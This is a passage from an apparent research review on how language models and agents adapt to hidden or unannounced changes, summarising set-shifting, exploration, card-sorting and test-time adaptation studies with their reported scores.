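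A frozen network can in principle track a moving target. If it has learned to average the last 17 observations in its context, it follows the random walk from the earlier sections with a mean squared error of 0.111. If the walk's typical step becomes ten times as large, the same rule has an error of 5.2, while repeating the last observation would give 1. The network can shorten its average only if it learned during training to infer the target's speed from the context. Training therefore determines which kinds of change the network can respond to, as the prior does for a Bayesian learner.

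The context is also limited in length, and some of it may be out of date. Run and Ding point out that a longer context provides more evidence in a fixed task, but after a change, the older part can mislead the model. That part may become useful again if the earlier conditions return. They argue that high average reward does not show that a model can adapt, and recommend measuring how quickly it recovers after a change and how strongly outdated context affects it.

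### What happens when the rules change unannounced

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, compared language models after a hidden change with the same models when nothing changed. The models handled scheduling requests using three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. The reliable group changed once early on. After turn 40, it either stayed the same, went back to the original group, or became the group that had never worked before. The models completed these shares of the following turns:

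| Model | No change | Back to the first group | Change to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst with a new group. GPT-5.5 did relatively well because it usually called several groups in the same turn. Even without a change, only about half of its calls went to the reliable group, so its low precision is not evidence that it failed to adapt.

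Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. Ye's accuracy measure is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change. With the instruction, it rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but hardly at all for MiMo-V2.5. The two stronger models therefore had enough evidence in their context but did not use it well by default. Ye tested the instruction in only eight runs per model.

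Change is often not the main difficulty. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions governed by a hidden rule, which they could run their own experiments to find. Partway through, the rule changed so that one factor stopped mattering, another began to matter, and a third reversed its effect. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, the models averaged 37, ranging from 8 for Llama 3.1 8B to 67 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Keeping the rule fixed raised scores by only 6.2 points on average, and GPT-6 Sol's score of 62 barely changed, so most of the shortfall would have occurred even if the rule had stayed the same. Letting the models see their past cases raised scores by 9.4 points, and part of the shortfall came from their poor choice of experiments.

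A model may also start with expectations that no longer hold. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on computer tasks in which one assumption behind a normally successful method was false. For example, a folder that is usually writable might be read-only. Average success fell from 84 to 53 per cent on one set of tasks, from 64 to 38 on another and from 56 to 40 on a third. The change was in place before each task began, so the outdated assumption came from the models' training rather than from earlier observations in their contexts.

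Telling the models what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. Singh and colleagues found that models often encountered evidence of the change but did not work out its cause. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a grid puzzle, where some models held on to early guesses about hidden rules. Training on altered environments improved results on new altered tasks.

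Training on similar changes does not always teach a neural network to keep up with them. Centaur, a language model that simulates participants in psychology experiments, was trained on a task in which the better of two options changed repeatedly. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur responded only weakly to a single change, and that its response varied widely between runs and was absent in some.

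Results conflict on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without notice. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models did not become more accurate the longer a new rule was in force, even though they were told that the rule would change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that most of GPT-4o's errors came from persisting with an old rule. But *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports human-level results for models that can process images. All these models are now old, and the way the cards are presented may affect the results as much as the ability to adapt does.

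How a system organizes its memory can greatly affect how well it adapts to change. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent had to open a locked door in a simulated pair of rooms, and the correct key changed without warning after 20 of 40 episodes. The agent kept a list of explicit rules, tested them by experiment and revised those that failed. It solved most episodes before and after the change. An agent with a fixed model of the environment rarely succeeded in the two versions of the task that added another hidden rule.

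A system can also combine context with weight updates. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares 14 ways of doing one or both, using a nine-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks. The results suggest that reinforcement learning during use can improve how the model uses the experience in its context. The environments' underlying structure never changed, so the comparison does not test recovery from a change. A system that keeps updating its weights also risks losing plasticity. The 109 tasks may be too few to reveal this, since the networks in the ImageNet experiment often improved before they declined.
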